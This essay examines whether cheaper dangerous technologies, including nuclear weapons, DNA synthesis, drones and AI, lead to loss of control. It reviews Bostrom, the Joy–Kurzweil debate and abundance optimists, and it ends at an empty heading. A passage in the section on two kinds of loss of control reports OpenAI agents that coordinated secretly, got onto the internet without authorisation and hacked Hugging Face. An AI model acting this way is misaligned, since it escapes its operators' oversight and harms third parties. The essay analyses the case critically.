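# Whether falling costs of powerful technology lead to loss of control over it

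## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Most technologies get cheaper after their invention, and cheaper technologies reach more people. This causes little concern with most goods, but writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same trend about technologies that could kill on a large scale. The computer scientist Bill Joy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman have each argued that dangerous capability will end up with people whom nobody can restrain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expect cheap energy, medicine and knowledge for nearly everyone.

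The technologies in this debate include nuclear weapons, synthetic DNA, small drones and AI models. The debate also involves a more speculative idea, the Singularity, a time when machines that improve machines would make technological change too fast to follow. Several terms, especially "cost" and "control", have more than one meaning, so people who seem to disagree are sometimes measuring different things.

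### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the pessimistic argument runs like this:

1. A dangerous capability gets cheaper.
2. More people, firms and states acquire it (this spread is its *diffusion*).
3. Some of the new holders are malicious or careless.
4. A single holder can do great harm.
5. Nobody can stop all of them.

Cars meet most of the conditions on this list. They became cheap enough for hundreds of millions of households. Some drivers are drunk, a few have driven into crowds on purpose, and no police force stops every one of them. Cars still don't threaten civilisation, because one driver with one car can kill at most some dozens of people. The argument would therefore fail for cars even if they met every other condition, because a single holder can't do enough harm.

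Any of the other steps can also fail independently. A capability may never get cheap. It may get cheap but not spread, because sellers vet their customers or because almost nobody wants it. It may spread only to holders with good reason to be careful. Or thousands of people may want to misuse it but all need a component made in one of three inspected factories. So each step has to be checked separately for nuclear weapons, DNA synthesis, small drones and AI models, because a conclusion about one doesn't carry over to the others.

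Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the most careful statement of the argument. It assumes three things about the present world. No government can watch its territory closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do what more than 99 per cent of people abhor. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And human motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. A technology creates a "Type-1 vulnerability" if, under these conditions, it is so destructive and so easy to use that the actions of those few make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely.

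Bostrom counts an event as devastation only if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether any such technology awaits discovery, though he thinks it unreasonable to feel confident that none does. The five steps above are looser than his definition in two ways. "Great harm" can mean the loss of a city, and the holders who cause it may be merely careless. The second difference matters a good deal because careless people are far more common than people who want to end civilisation.

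Much of the argument's force comes from simple multiplication. If *N* people hold a capability, a share *p* of them would misuse it, and the authorities stop a share *c* of those, then the expected number of people who get through is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*).

If *p* were one person in a million, an invented figure, the chance of finding even one such person among a hundred holders would be about one in ten thousand. A hundred million holders would include about a hundred of them. If the police caught each with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that at least one got through would still be about 63 per cent. Catching that many would be a great success if the technology were cars, but even one person getting through with a weapon that kills millions would be a catastrophe. The amount of harm per holder and the possibility of stopping people therefore have to be assessed together, even though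 either can defeat the argument on its own.

The weakest part of the calculation is *p*. Bostrom reasons that any randomly selected person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to commit mass destruction, whether out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion. But the people who acquire a dangerous capability are seldom a random sample. If it takes years of training in a laboratory, they may be steadier than average, and their colleagues may notice when they aren't. If anyone can order it by post, the people who seek it out may be worse than average. The risk depends on how many people are both able and willing to cause mass destruction, and a falling price is direct evidence only about how many are able.

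### Price and full cost

The purchase price of a tool is one part of the full cost of using it, which also includes skill, materials, organisation and the risk of arrest. A used car may cost a few thousand dollars, but robbing a bank with it also requires someone who can drive fast and accomplices, who want their share and may talk, and the number plate leads the police to the owner.

Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear device, with a yield of a few kilotons, in a full year of work. Even if every part were free, the group would have to feed itself, stay together and stay hidden for that year. Bostrom judges that such a world might not quite count as vulnerable in his sense, since most cities would probably escape, although the threat from a well-resourced terrorist group would rise substantially. Now suppose the same five people could use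 that year to produce a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release. This would be no easier than building the bomb, but the world would clearly be vulnerable, because one success anywhere would be enough. The more harm a single incident can do, the harder it can be to carry out and still leave the world vulnerable.

The risk of arrest is an unusual part of the full cost because its size depends on the person. An ordinary criminal weighs years in prison against the proceeds. Someone who expects to die in the attack doesn't, so for them the full cost may be much closer to the purchase price. Police can still catch such people but can't count on deterring them.

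The price of skill tends to fall more slowly than the price of equipment. Much laboratory and engineering work, like driving, requires skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not convey. This kind of skill is called *tacit knowledge*. One of the main disputes over biological weapons is how much tacit knowledge a given weapon requires and whether AI models can now supply some of it.

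A *bottleneck* is an input that stays scarce however cheap the other inputs become, and that somebody can monitor. If all the world's petrol came from a handful of refineries, whoever controlled the refineries would have some control over every car. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very difficult and expensive to produce. For AI, a possible bottleneck is computing hardware. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) explains that the large data centres behind leading models are hard to hide and that their chips come from an extremely concentrated supply chain. He also argues that this bottleneck weakens as smaller models, which need far less hardware, become able to do what only large ones could do before.

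### A fixed capability and the frontier

Whether a technology is getting cheaper depends on whether one measures a fixed capability or the frontier. A *fixed capability* is a stated level of performance whose cost can be tracked from year to year, such as a car that carries four people at 100 kilometres an hour. The *frontier* is the best performance anyone has reached at a given date, whatever it costs, such as that of the fastest racing car in the world. The family car can get cheaper every year while the racing team's budget doubles.

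AI shows the same split on a larger scale. Kembery quotes a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that if trends at the time continued, the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall by a factor of roughly 1,000 within five years, or about fourfold each year. At that rate, he reckoned, training a model in 2029 to match the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car. He also cites an estimate that training a model with ten times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might cost billions of dollars. Both figures can be right, because the first is for reaching a fixed level of capability and the second is for training with more computing power. Kembery warned that unknown limits might stop models from shrinking further, and the cost of training doesn't include the skill and organisation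 that are also needed.

Gains in efficiency lower the cost of a given capability, so more actors can afford it (the *access effect*). They also give the biggest spenders more performance for the same money (the *performance effect*). The leaders can therefore stay ahead while everyone else reaches the capabilities the leaders used to have.

Which of the two costs matters depends on the kind of harm. A pathogen that could kill millions in 2026 could do the same to an unprepared population in 2036, even if some laboratory had built something far more advanced in the meantime. In this case, the cost of the fixed capability matters more. But if the defenders have the most advanced technology and can use it, the gap between them and the attackers matters more.

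The *offence–defence balance* is how much harm an attacker can do for a given outlay, compared with what it costs to prevent that harm. A row of steel posts, for example, cheaply protects a market against every driver who might attack it with a car. Bostrom allows for such defences at the scale he considers, since in his account a vulnerability closes once some technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop the damage.

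The balance between attack and defence differs between fields, and AI may change it further. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect that attack and defence in computer security can keep pace with each other, because both are mostly digital work that AI can speed up. They are less hopeful about biology. AI might accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. A fall in the cost of designing both would therefore help the attacker more.

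### Two ways of losing control

A father can lose control of the family car because his teenage son has taken the keys, in which case the car works but the wrong person has it. He can also lose control of it because the brakes fail while he is driving, and the car then does something he doesn't want.

People use "loss of control" in two senses when they discuss AI. *Loss of control over access* means that states or developers can no longer decide who has a technology or stop its harmful use. *Loss of control over an AI system* means that the system acts against the intentions of whoever runs it. The five steps lead to loss of control over access. Chan and colleagues also separate the two senses, listing biological and cyber attacks as one risk and loss of control over AI systems as another.

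An incident they describe shows how easily the two are confused. OpenAI set roughly 1,200 of its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because a developer lost control of its agents and a cyberattack followed, the case is easy to mistake for one in which a dangerous capability spread to outsiders. No outsider had acquired the agents, and nobody's ability to keep such systems from outsiders had failed, so the incident is evidence about how AI systems behave under supervision and almost none about whether falling costs put them into the wrong hands.

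In the reverse case, no one can control access to a system, but the system does exactly what its user wants. For example, someone could download an *open-weight model* and use it to break into a hospital's computers. The developer of such a model has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it.

The two claims need different evidence because they have different causes. To show a loss of control over access, one has to count the holders of a capability and find out whether anyone can restrain them. To show a loss of control over a system, one has to observe it departing from its operator's intentions, which can happen even with a single operator. The remedies also differ. Keeping a model inside one company reduces the number of holders to one but doesn't by itself change how the model behaves. Making the model reliably obedient doesn't stop murderers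 from using it.

If thousands of groups run powerful systems, some will supervise them badly, and there will be more places where a system could escape its operator's control. This is plausible, but it is a further claim that needs its own evidence about how those groups supervise their systems.

### The Singularity thesis and the abundance account

The *Singularity thesis* is the claim that technological progress, mainly through machines that improve machines, will become so fast that life changes in ways no one can predict. It has three main versions.

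In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could in turn build a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues use the term for an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

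In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, emphasized the limits of prediction. He thought that once minds greater than human drove progress, people would reach a point "where our models must be discarded". He also quoted Good's claim that the machine would be the last invention people need make, including the proviso, which readers often forget, that it be docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Control here means control over a system, which Vinge did not believe anyone could keep.

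The third version is from Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that technology builds on itself, so its speed and cost-effectiveness rise exponentially. The Singularity, in his account, is the period when this growth looks almost vertical to people as they are now. He rejected the idea that nothing can be said about life afterwards, and expected the new intelligence to carry on human civilisation. He also wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control", by which he meant the pace of change, but he did not think this loss of control would be disastrous.

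Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that the modest forms of these versions support each other, while their strong forms tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's price curves smoothly past the arrival of superhuman AI assumes that the future stays predictable, which contradicts Vinge, and that progress follows its old pattern, which contradicts Good.

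Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>,

where *A* measures an AI system's capability, *k* is a constant, and *r* sets how strongly present capability feeds further growth. When *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is greater than 1, *A* climbs towards infinity at a definite date, and a mathematician would call that a singularity. With *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and a starting value of 1, for instance, *A* reaches 2 after half a unit of time, 10 after 0.9 and 100 after 0.99, and the formula blows up at 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since some limit would stop the real process earlier. He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential and still have no such date, as with d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*. Kurzweil's use of the word is the loose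 one. He says himself that his growth rates stay finite.

Kurzweil's is the only one of the three versions that is directly about cost. Good's is about the most advanced AI, where an intelligence explosion might concentrate capability before spreading it. Ord, for example, expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

The *abundance account* is the view that falling costs will make energy, health, knowledge and goods plentiful for nearly everyone. It doesn't require a Singularity, though one might speed it up; Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring benefits such as medical cures years or decades sooner. It does require the first two steps of the pessimistic argument, since people must be able to afford a technology, and then actually get it, before they can benefit from it. After those steps, the abundance account is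 concerned with the total benefit to ordinary users, while the pessimistic argument is concerned with what the worst user can do. Cheap cars let many families reach a hospital, and the occasional murderous driver barely reduces that benefit. If one driver could destroy every hospital on a continent, the same benefit would count for much less, and an optimist would have to explain why nobody would do it or who would stop them.

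## Bill Joy's warning and Ray Kurzweil's reply

In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He had spent 25 years building software and microprocessors, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. Joy (2000) argued that the most promising technologies of the new century could also wipe out humanity, and that people should give some of them up. The best-known reply came from Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy.

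### Weapons that need only knowledge

Joy contrasted the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which companies were developing for profit. By nanotechnology he mainly meant "assemblers", machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, raw materials that were practically unobtainable and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale work. He warned that small groups and even individuals would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, to misuse the new technologies. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

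If Joy was right, the new technologies would have no bottleneck, because anyone can copy an idea. This goes further than saying that a technology gets cheaper, since even a very cheap bomb would need uranium. It is also the weakest part of the essay, because Joy treated knowledge as a single thing. A laboratory protocol can be sent round the world in a second, but the tacit knowledge needed to make it work can't, so the protocol may reach millions of people and be usable by very few of them. His argument holds only if that skill becomes as easy to copy as the protocol, and he didn't explain how it would.

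Joy worried most about self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a microbe or tiny machine that copies itself can become very many. If a microbe doubled every hour and nothing stopped it, a single cell would become about 17 million within a day. An attacker pays only for the first one, so the size of the attack no longer depends on their budget. Joy took his biological example from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes insane after the murder of his family and releases a disease that kills selectively. His example from nanotechnology was "gray goo", a scenario from the engineer Eric Drexler in which artificial bacteria spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. A laboratory accident could start it. Joy also thought an attacker could aim such devices at one region or one genetic group, and so wouldn't have to be suicidal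 to use them.

Joy also feared that an intelligent robot would soon make improved copies of itself and that people might not survive the competition. That would be a loss of control over a system, and it could start in one rich company's laboratory even if nobody else could afford a robot. His fear that one angry biologist could make a plague is about losing control over access, and only this fear depends on falling costs. Joy moves between the two without noting the difference.

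### The forecast they shared

Joy said his alarm began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a conference and got part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the *law of accelerating returns*. Engineers use each generation of tools to make the next, so better tools speed up improvement, and the cost of a fixed capability falls by a similar fraction in every period.

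Suppose that a certain amount of computing costs $1 million and that the price halves every two years. After *t* years the price is

$1,000,000 × (1/2)<sup>*t*/2</sup>.

That comes to $500,000 after two years, about $31,000 after ten, about $1,000 after twenty and about $30 after thirty. Within a working lifetime, something only a large organisation could buy becomes affordable to almost anyone, even though the price falls at the same rate every year. If the price halved every year instead, it would reach about $1,000 in ten years.

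Kurzweil thought the halving time was shrinking. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that it had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He attributed this to people investing more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but he expected a new method to replace it each time, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. In a short restatement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he added that manufacturers were making exponentially more chips, so computing was spreading as well as getting cheaper.

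People underestimate such trends because they expect the present pace to continue. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told a committee of the US House of Representatives about biochemists in 1985 who had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in 15 years. At a constant pace, the job would have taken 10,000 years, but if yearly output had doubled each year, they would have finished in the fourteenth year.

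Joy had his own reasons to accept the forecast. He had helped design microprocessors, and until 1999 he thought that progress in chips might hit physical limits around 2010. Then a physicist told him that circuits made from single molecules were now practical, and he concluded that by 2030 people would probably build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is a doubling every 18 months. This was more cautious than Kurzweil's yearly doubling, which would give a factor of about a billion over the same 30 years.

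Kurzweil often found himself defending Joy against sceptics. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that it would take that long at the current rate of progress, but he expected progress to accelerate enough to get there in 25. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) also accepted that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He was an optimist, but according to Joy he gave humanity only a "better than even chance" of surviving. The two men agreed on where technology was going but disagreed about how well people could defend themselves against it, and so about what to do beforehand.

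### Relinquishment

Joy proposed *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He chose this partly because he had ruled out defence. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy answered that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body, and that shields against the other technologies would come too late or be just as dangerous.

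Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. According to Joy, the Americans saw that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. A country that developed them would be paying for its enemies' research. International treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. The treaty set up no inspectorate, and talks on adding verification collapsed in 2001.

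Joy admitted that verification would be difficult. Inspectors can measure radioactivity and detect a nuclear test, and military nuclear work is reasonably distinct from civilian work. But in genetics or nanotechnology, forbidden research may look just like permitted research, and companies want to keep the details secret from their competitors. He expected enforcement to require inspection on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and the public to resist the loss of privacy. Scientists would need to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and have the courage to report violations.

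Kurzweil objected that a broad ban would fail. He argued that no government could stop nanotechnology by closing one project, because the field grows out of a trend towards smaller parts across all of industry. A ban, he said, would drive the work underground and leave only terrorists with the expertise. In his testimony he added that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology, which only a totalitarian state could enforce. Foresight Institute published excerpts from a debate between Kurzweil, Joy and others at Carnegie Mellon University, in which Kurzweil made the same point and Joy called for some limits on the information that individuals can obtain.

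A ban would also deprive people of the benefits, an argument Kurzweil developed in later books. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might one day misuse the same techniques.

Kurzweil accepted some relinquishment, but wanted it to be "fine-grained". He supported a proposed guideline under which researchers would not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also favoured the "broadcast architecture", a design that deliberately creates a bottleneck by making a machine fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. He acknowledged that this can't work for ordinary microbes, because they carry their own instructions. He also accepted regulation and computer-assisted police surveillance, so he and Joy differ over tyranny in degree.

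In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More argued that open societies should develop the dangerous technologies faster in order to have the best defences. He expected careless or hostile developers to ignore even fine-grained limits, so he thought partial relinquishment would only disarm responsible ones. He put the chances of a worldwide agreement at practically zero, since governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. The nuclear comparison supports him less clearly than he suggested, because only nine states have nuclear weapons in 2026, although the scarcity of uranium and plutonium fit for bombs has helped to keep the number down.

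More also thought relinquishment immoral. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. Joy's wager is good only if relinquishment does little harm and makes extinction much less likely. More denied both, arguing that the sick would go on dying of diseases the new technologies could have cured and that humanity would be no safer. In a world of six billion people, a ban that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average, about as many people as die in a year from all causes. That could justify a short delay in finding cures, but a long delay might cause more deaths than the ban prevented, unless one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. More would not have relied on this calculation, because he valued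 the search for knowledge above mere survival.

### The computer virus as a test case

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep pace was the history of computer viruses. When self-copying programs first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through, but an "immune system" of technical countermeasures developed. Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit from computers, though he showed no calculation. In the Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he credited this success to openness, arguing that responsible people could easily get the knowledge they needed to fight viruses and that restrictions would have slowed them down.

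This has mostly held up for computers. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), another reply to Joy, mentions the "I love you" virus, which spread from a student's computer in Manila and crippled machines around the world. One person with cheap equipment could do that, much as Joy feared, but people repaired the machines and went on using them. Some later attacks did serious harm. In 2017 a program called WannaCry forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, though hospitals have kept their computers.

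The comparison between computer viruses and living ones is much less convincing. The owner of an infected computer can wipe it and restore the files from a backup, but nobody can bring back a person killed by a virus. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, whereas a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Brown and Duguid observe that users can also disconnect their computers. People can isolate themselves from one another only for a while and with great hardship.

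Kurzweil's measure of success doesn't address Joy's fear either. He compared total damage with total benefit, but the damage from thousands of minor viruses is a poor guide to the worst one somebody could release. A defence that lets through one attack in a thousand is good enough only if no single attack can do great harm.

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses seldom kill, and claimed that it strengthened his case. Because these viruses are mostly harmless, he argued, more people release them and defenders put less effort into stopping them. Fewer people would release something lethal, and defenders would work much harder to stop it. Both points are plausible, but a lethal replicator needs only one person to release it, and defenders may not begin that work until afterwards. Such a delay can be deadly even when the response is extraordinarily fast. In the Covid-19 pandemic,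 whatever its origin, doctors were giving people vaccines within a year, but millions still died before most of the world could get a dose.

In his testimony, Kurzweil himself pointed out another weakness. Programmers can write and release a defence almost without regulation, while makers of drugs and vaccines must follow rules that slow them at every step. They also can't ethically expose people to a biological weapon to test a treatment. Terrorists don't face these delays. Kurzweil therefore wanted governments to change the rules and give much higher priority to defences such as antiviral drugs. His claim that biological defences would keep pace depended on governments doing so.

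### The institutions Joy left out

John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, accused Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They argued that he saw the technology but overlooked the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that would shape it.

Their chief example was nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist at the California Institute of Technology predicted that households would run on their own supply of uranium. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but technical problems, protesters, regulators and worried neighbours got in the way, and the country ended up with about 100. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until boycotts and protests forced their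 makers to retreat. The two complained that forecasters tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

In their longer reply, Brown and Duguid applied the point to self-replication. An Australasian seaweed had spread along the French coast because it found a niche without predators. The first artificial replicators, they argued, would by contrast be feeble and depend on carefully controlled surroundings, through which people could restrain them. Biotechnology laboratories also monitor one another, which makes a secret release harder to carry out and easier to trace.

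These examples show that a technology can fail to spread even when experts think its spread is inevitable. They are less reassuring about a small group of attackers. A power company needs customers, licences and tolerant neighbours, and a farmer has to sell the crop, but someone making a weapon in secret needs no such consent. Mutual oversight among laboratories is more relevant to that threat, as long as dangerous work requires a laboratory. The argument about feeble replicators applies much better to nanotechnology than to genetics, because many microbes already thrive outside the laboratory.

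Another critic, Michael Dertouzos of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a debate with Kurzweil that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same over time (Kurzweil, 2001, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*). Joy could have accepted this and still been alarmed. If the share of would-be murderers stays constant while each can kill a thousand times as many people, the danger grows a thousandfold, and everyone else's good intentions reduce it only if they lead to a working defence.

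### The forecasts after a quarter of a century

Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. In the exchange with Dertouzos, Kurzweil expected self-replicating nanotechnology to be feasible in the 2020s, "if not sooner". As of 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that can copy itself in the wild. Molecular electronics also didn't become the enormously lucrative business that Joy predicted for the 2000s, and chipmakers kept improving silicon instead. Relinquishment can't explain this, because governments spent heavily on nanotechnology. The engineering was harder than both men thought. Brown and Duguid judged this better, pointing out that no one had laid out a detailed route from computer simulations to working devices.

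The price of computing kept falling, but not as fast as Kurzweil expected. He forecast that around 2023 $1,000 would buy 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> a second at standard precision, or about 1/400 of what he forecast per dollar. With the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use, the card still falls short by a factor of a few dozen.

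Genetic engineering tools became cheaper and spread widely, and in 2002 American researchers built an infectious poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Kurzweil told Congress in 2003 that genetic engineering was the most immediate danger, whereas More had dismissed it as insignificant beside nanotechnology and runaway AI. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, returned to Joy's warning in discussing biological weapons. So far no terrorist has caused mass death with an engineered pathogen. This is evidence against the view that such attacks would be frequent, but it doesn't rule out a rare catastrophe. If the chance of one were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 77 per cent chance of going 26 years without one.

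Joy's date for an intelligent robot, 2030, has not yet arrived. Brown and Duguid thought in 2000 that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and learning abilities of a five-year-old. AI models now hold conversations and write software, so that doubt now looks wrong, at least about language. Kurzweil, who expected computers to read with understanding by the 2010s, came much closer. Brown and Duguid also thought that artificial life would pose little threat until it had a social existence and could, for instance, "engineer a cartel". The OpenAI agents that coordinated their attack on Hugging Face over a makeshift message board showed some of that social ability. Anyone with an AI model's file can copy it almost for free, but no physical robot can build another by itself. Robots still come from factories that depend on people and long supply chains.

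## The case that falling costs bring abundance

Many entrepreneurs and investors were enthusiastic about Kurzweil's price curves. One was Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE technology contests, who set up Singularity University with Kurzweil in 2008. In 2012, Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler argued in *Abundance* that within a generation technology could give everyone on Earth goods and services that only the rich used to have.

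Diamandis and Kotler open with the example of aluminium. According to a well-known story, Napoleon III gave aluminium cutlery to his most honoured guests and gold cutlery to the rest. Aluminium is among the most common elements in the Earth's crust, but extracting it from ore was extremely difficult until 1886, when two chemists found a way to do it with electricity. It is now cheap enough to use as sandwich wrap and throw away. Diamandis and Kotler conclude that many things are scarce only because nobody has yet found a cheap way to get at them.

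In *Bold* (2015), Diamandis and Kotler describe six stages that take a product from scarce to common, and photography went through all of them. In 1975 a Kodak engineer built a camera that turned pictures into data (*digitized*). Its images had 0.01 megapixels, and for years the resolution kept doubling but the pictures were still useless, so the growth was *deceptive*. Then digital cameras became good enough to ruin the market for film (*disruptive*). An extra photograph cost nothing (*demonetized*), cameras were built into phones (*dematerialized*), and billions of people could take pictures (*democratized*). Diamandis and Kotler welcome this last stage, which is the one that worries pessimists.

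Kurzweil made a similar case in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He documented long-run improvements in literacy, poverty and health, and predicted that food, housing and medicine would become cheaper, as computing had, when software came to control how people make them.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices. If the price of electricity halves, a household that spent $200 a month on it can use as much as before and have $100 left over, as if its income had risen. Andreessen wants technology to push prices down until physical goods are as cheap as pencils. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, with the rest going to other people.

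Altman concentrates on intelligence and energy, which he thinks limit everything else. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and wrote that lower prices lead to much more use. Four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that the cost of intelligence would approach the cost of electricity. He thinks land and luxury goods may still become much more expensive, and he grants that technology doesn't bring equality by itself. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman (2025) speculated that 10 gigawatts of computing might be enough to find a cure for cancer or to tutor every student on Earth, and that a shortage of computing would force people to choose between them.

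### How production lowers cost

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Workers get faster with practice, managers waste less material, and larger orders justify better machines. The percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of total output is the *learning rate*. If the learning rate is *L* and the first cost is *C*, the cost after *n* doublings is

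*C* × (1 − *L*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At a learning rate of 20 per cent, something that cost $100 costs $80 after one doubling of total output, $64 after two and about $11 after ten. The lower price attracts more buyers, whose purchases raise total output and lower the cost again.

Under Wright's rule, cost falls with cumulative output, while under Kurzweil's law it falls with time. The two give the same curve as long as cumulative output doubles at regular intervals. If sales stop growing, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so under Wright's rule the price falls more and more slowly. A weapon that only a few governments buy therefore won't get much cheaper through production experience, but a component that millions of ordinary customers want may become very cheap for attackers as well. Costs can also rise with experience, as they did when companies built more nuclear power stations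 in the United States.

### Solar panels

In 1958 American engineers put solar cells on the satellite Vanguard 1. The cells were extraordinarily expensive, but a satellite can't be connected to the grid. As the price fell, panels became worth buying for navigation buoys and remote telephone relays, then for roofs, and eventually for power stations. Each group of buyers helped pay for the bigger factories and thinner slices of silicon that made panels affordable to the next. Governments also helped. Japan and Germany subsidised rooftop panels when solar electricity still cost several times as much as power from the grid, and Chinese authorities helped manufacturers expand.

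By Our World in Data's figures, a solar module cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, both in 2019 dollars. Over the same period the world's total installed capacity rose from about 0.3 megawatts to about 580,000, which is nearly 21 doublings. The learning rate therefore follows from

(1 − *L*)<sup>21</sup> = 0.38 / 106,

which gives about 24 per cent. Estimates that use all the years in between, and not just the first and last, mostly come out between 20 and 25 per cent.

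The world's total solar capacity passed 2 million megawatts in 2024. Installers added about 600,000 megawatts that year, roughly the world's total at the end of 2019. By 2025 Chinese factories were selling modules for around $0.10 a watt, less than half the price the learning curve predicts. Learning doesn't explain all of that drop, because manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at a loss.

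Electricity can stay expensive even when solar modules are cheap. An American household pays about $3 a watt for a rooftop system, and free modules would cut that price by only about a tenth. Most of the money goes on labour, wiring, permits and finding customers. Some 700 million people still have no electricity, although modules cost less than 1 per cent of what they did in 1976. Costs beyond the purchase price, which can hold back an attacker, also keep benefits from the poor.

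Solar panels have spread far beyond anyone's plans. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of them, largely because households and firms wanted to escape high tariffs and power cuts. Electricity companies lost customers, but the government lost no control that public safety depends on, because solar panels have hardly any harmful uses to prevent. Each extra panel gives its owner a little more electricity. A careless or malicious owner might start a fire, and a billion owners would start a fair number of fires, but none of them could use a panel to do mass harm.

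The inverter, which turns a panel's output into mains current, comes closest to being an exception. Many inverters are connected to the internet, so a hacker who broke into a manufacturer's servers might switch off thousands of systems at once and destabilise a grid. That danger comes from central access to many panels, which owning a cheap panel doesn't provide. The pessimistic argument therefore fails for solar panels at the same step as for cars, and their harmless spread is almost no evidence about a technology with which one person could kill thousands.

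### What the optimists write about misuse

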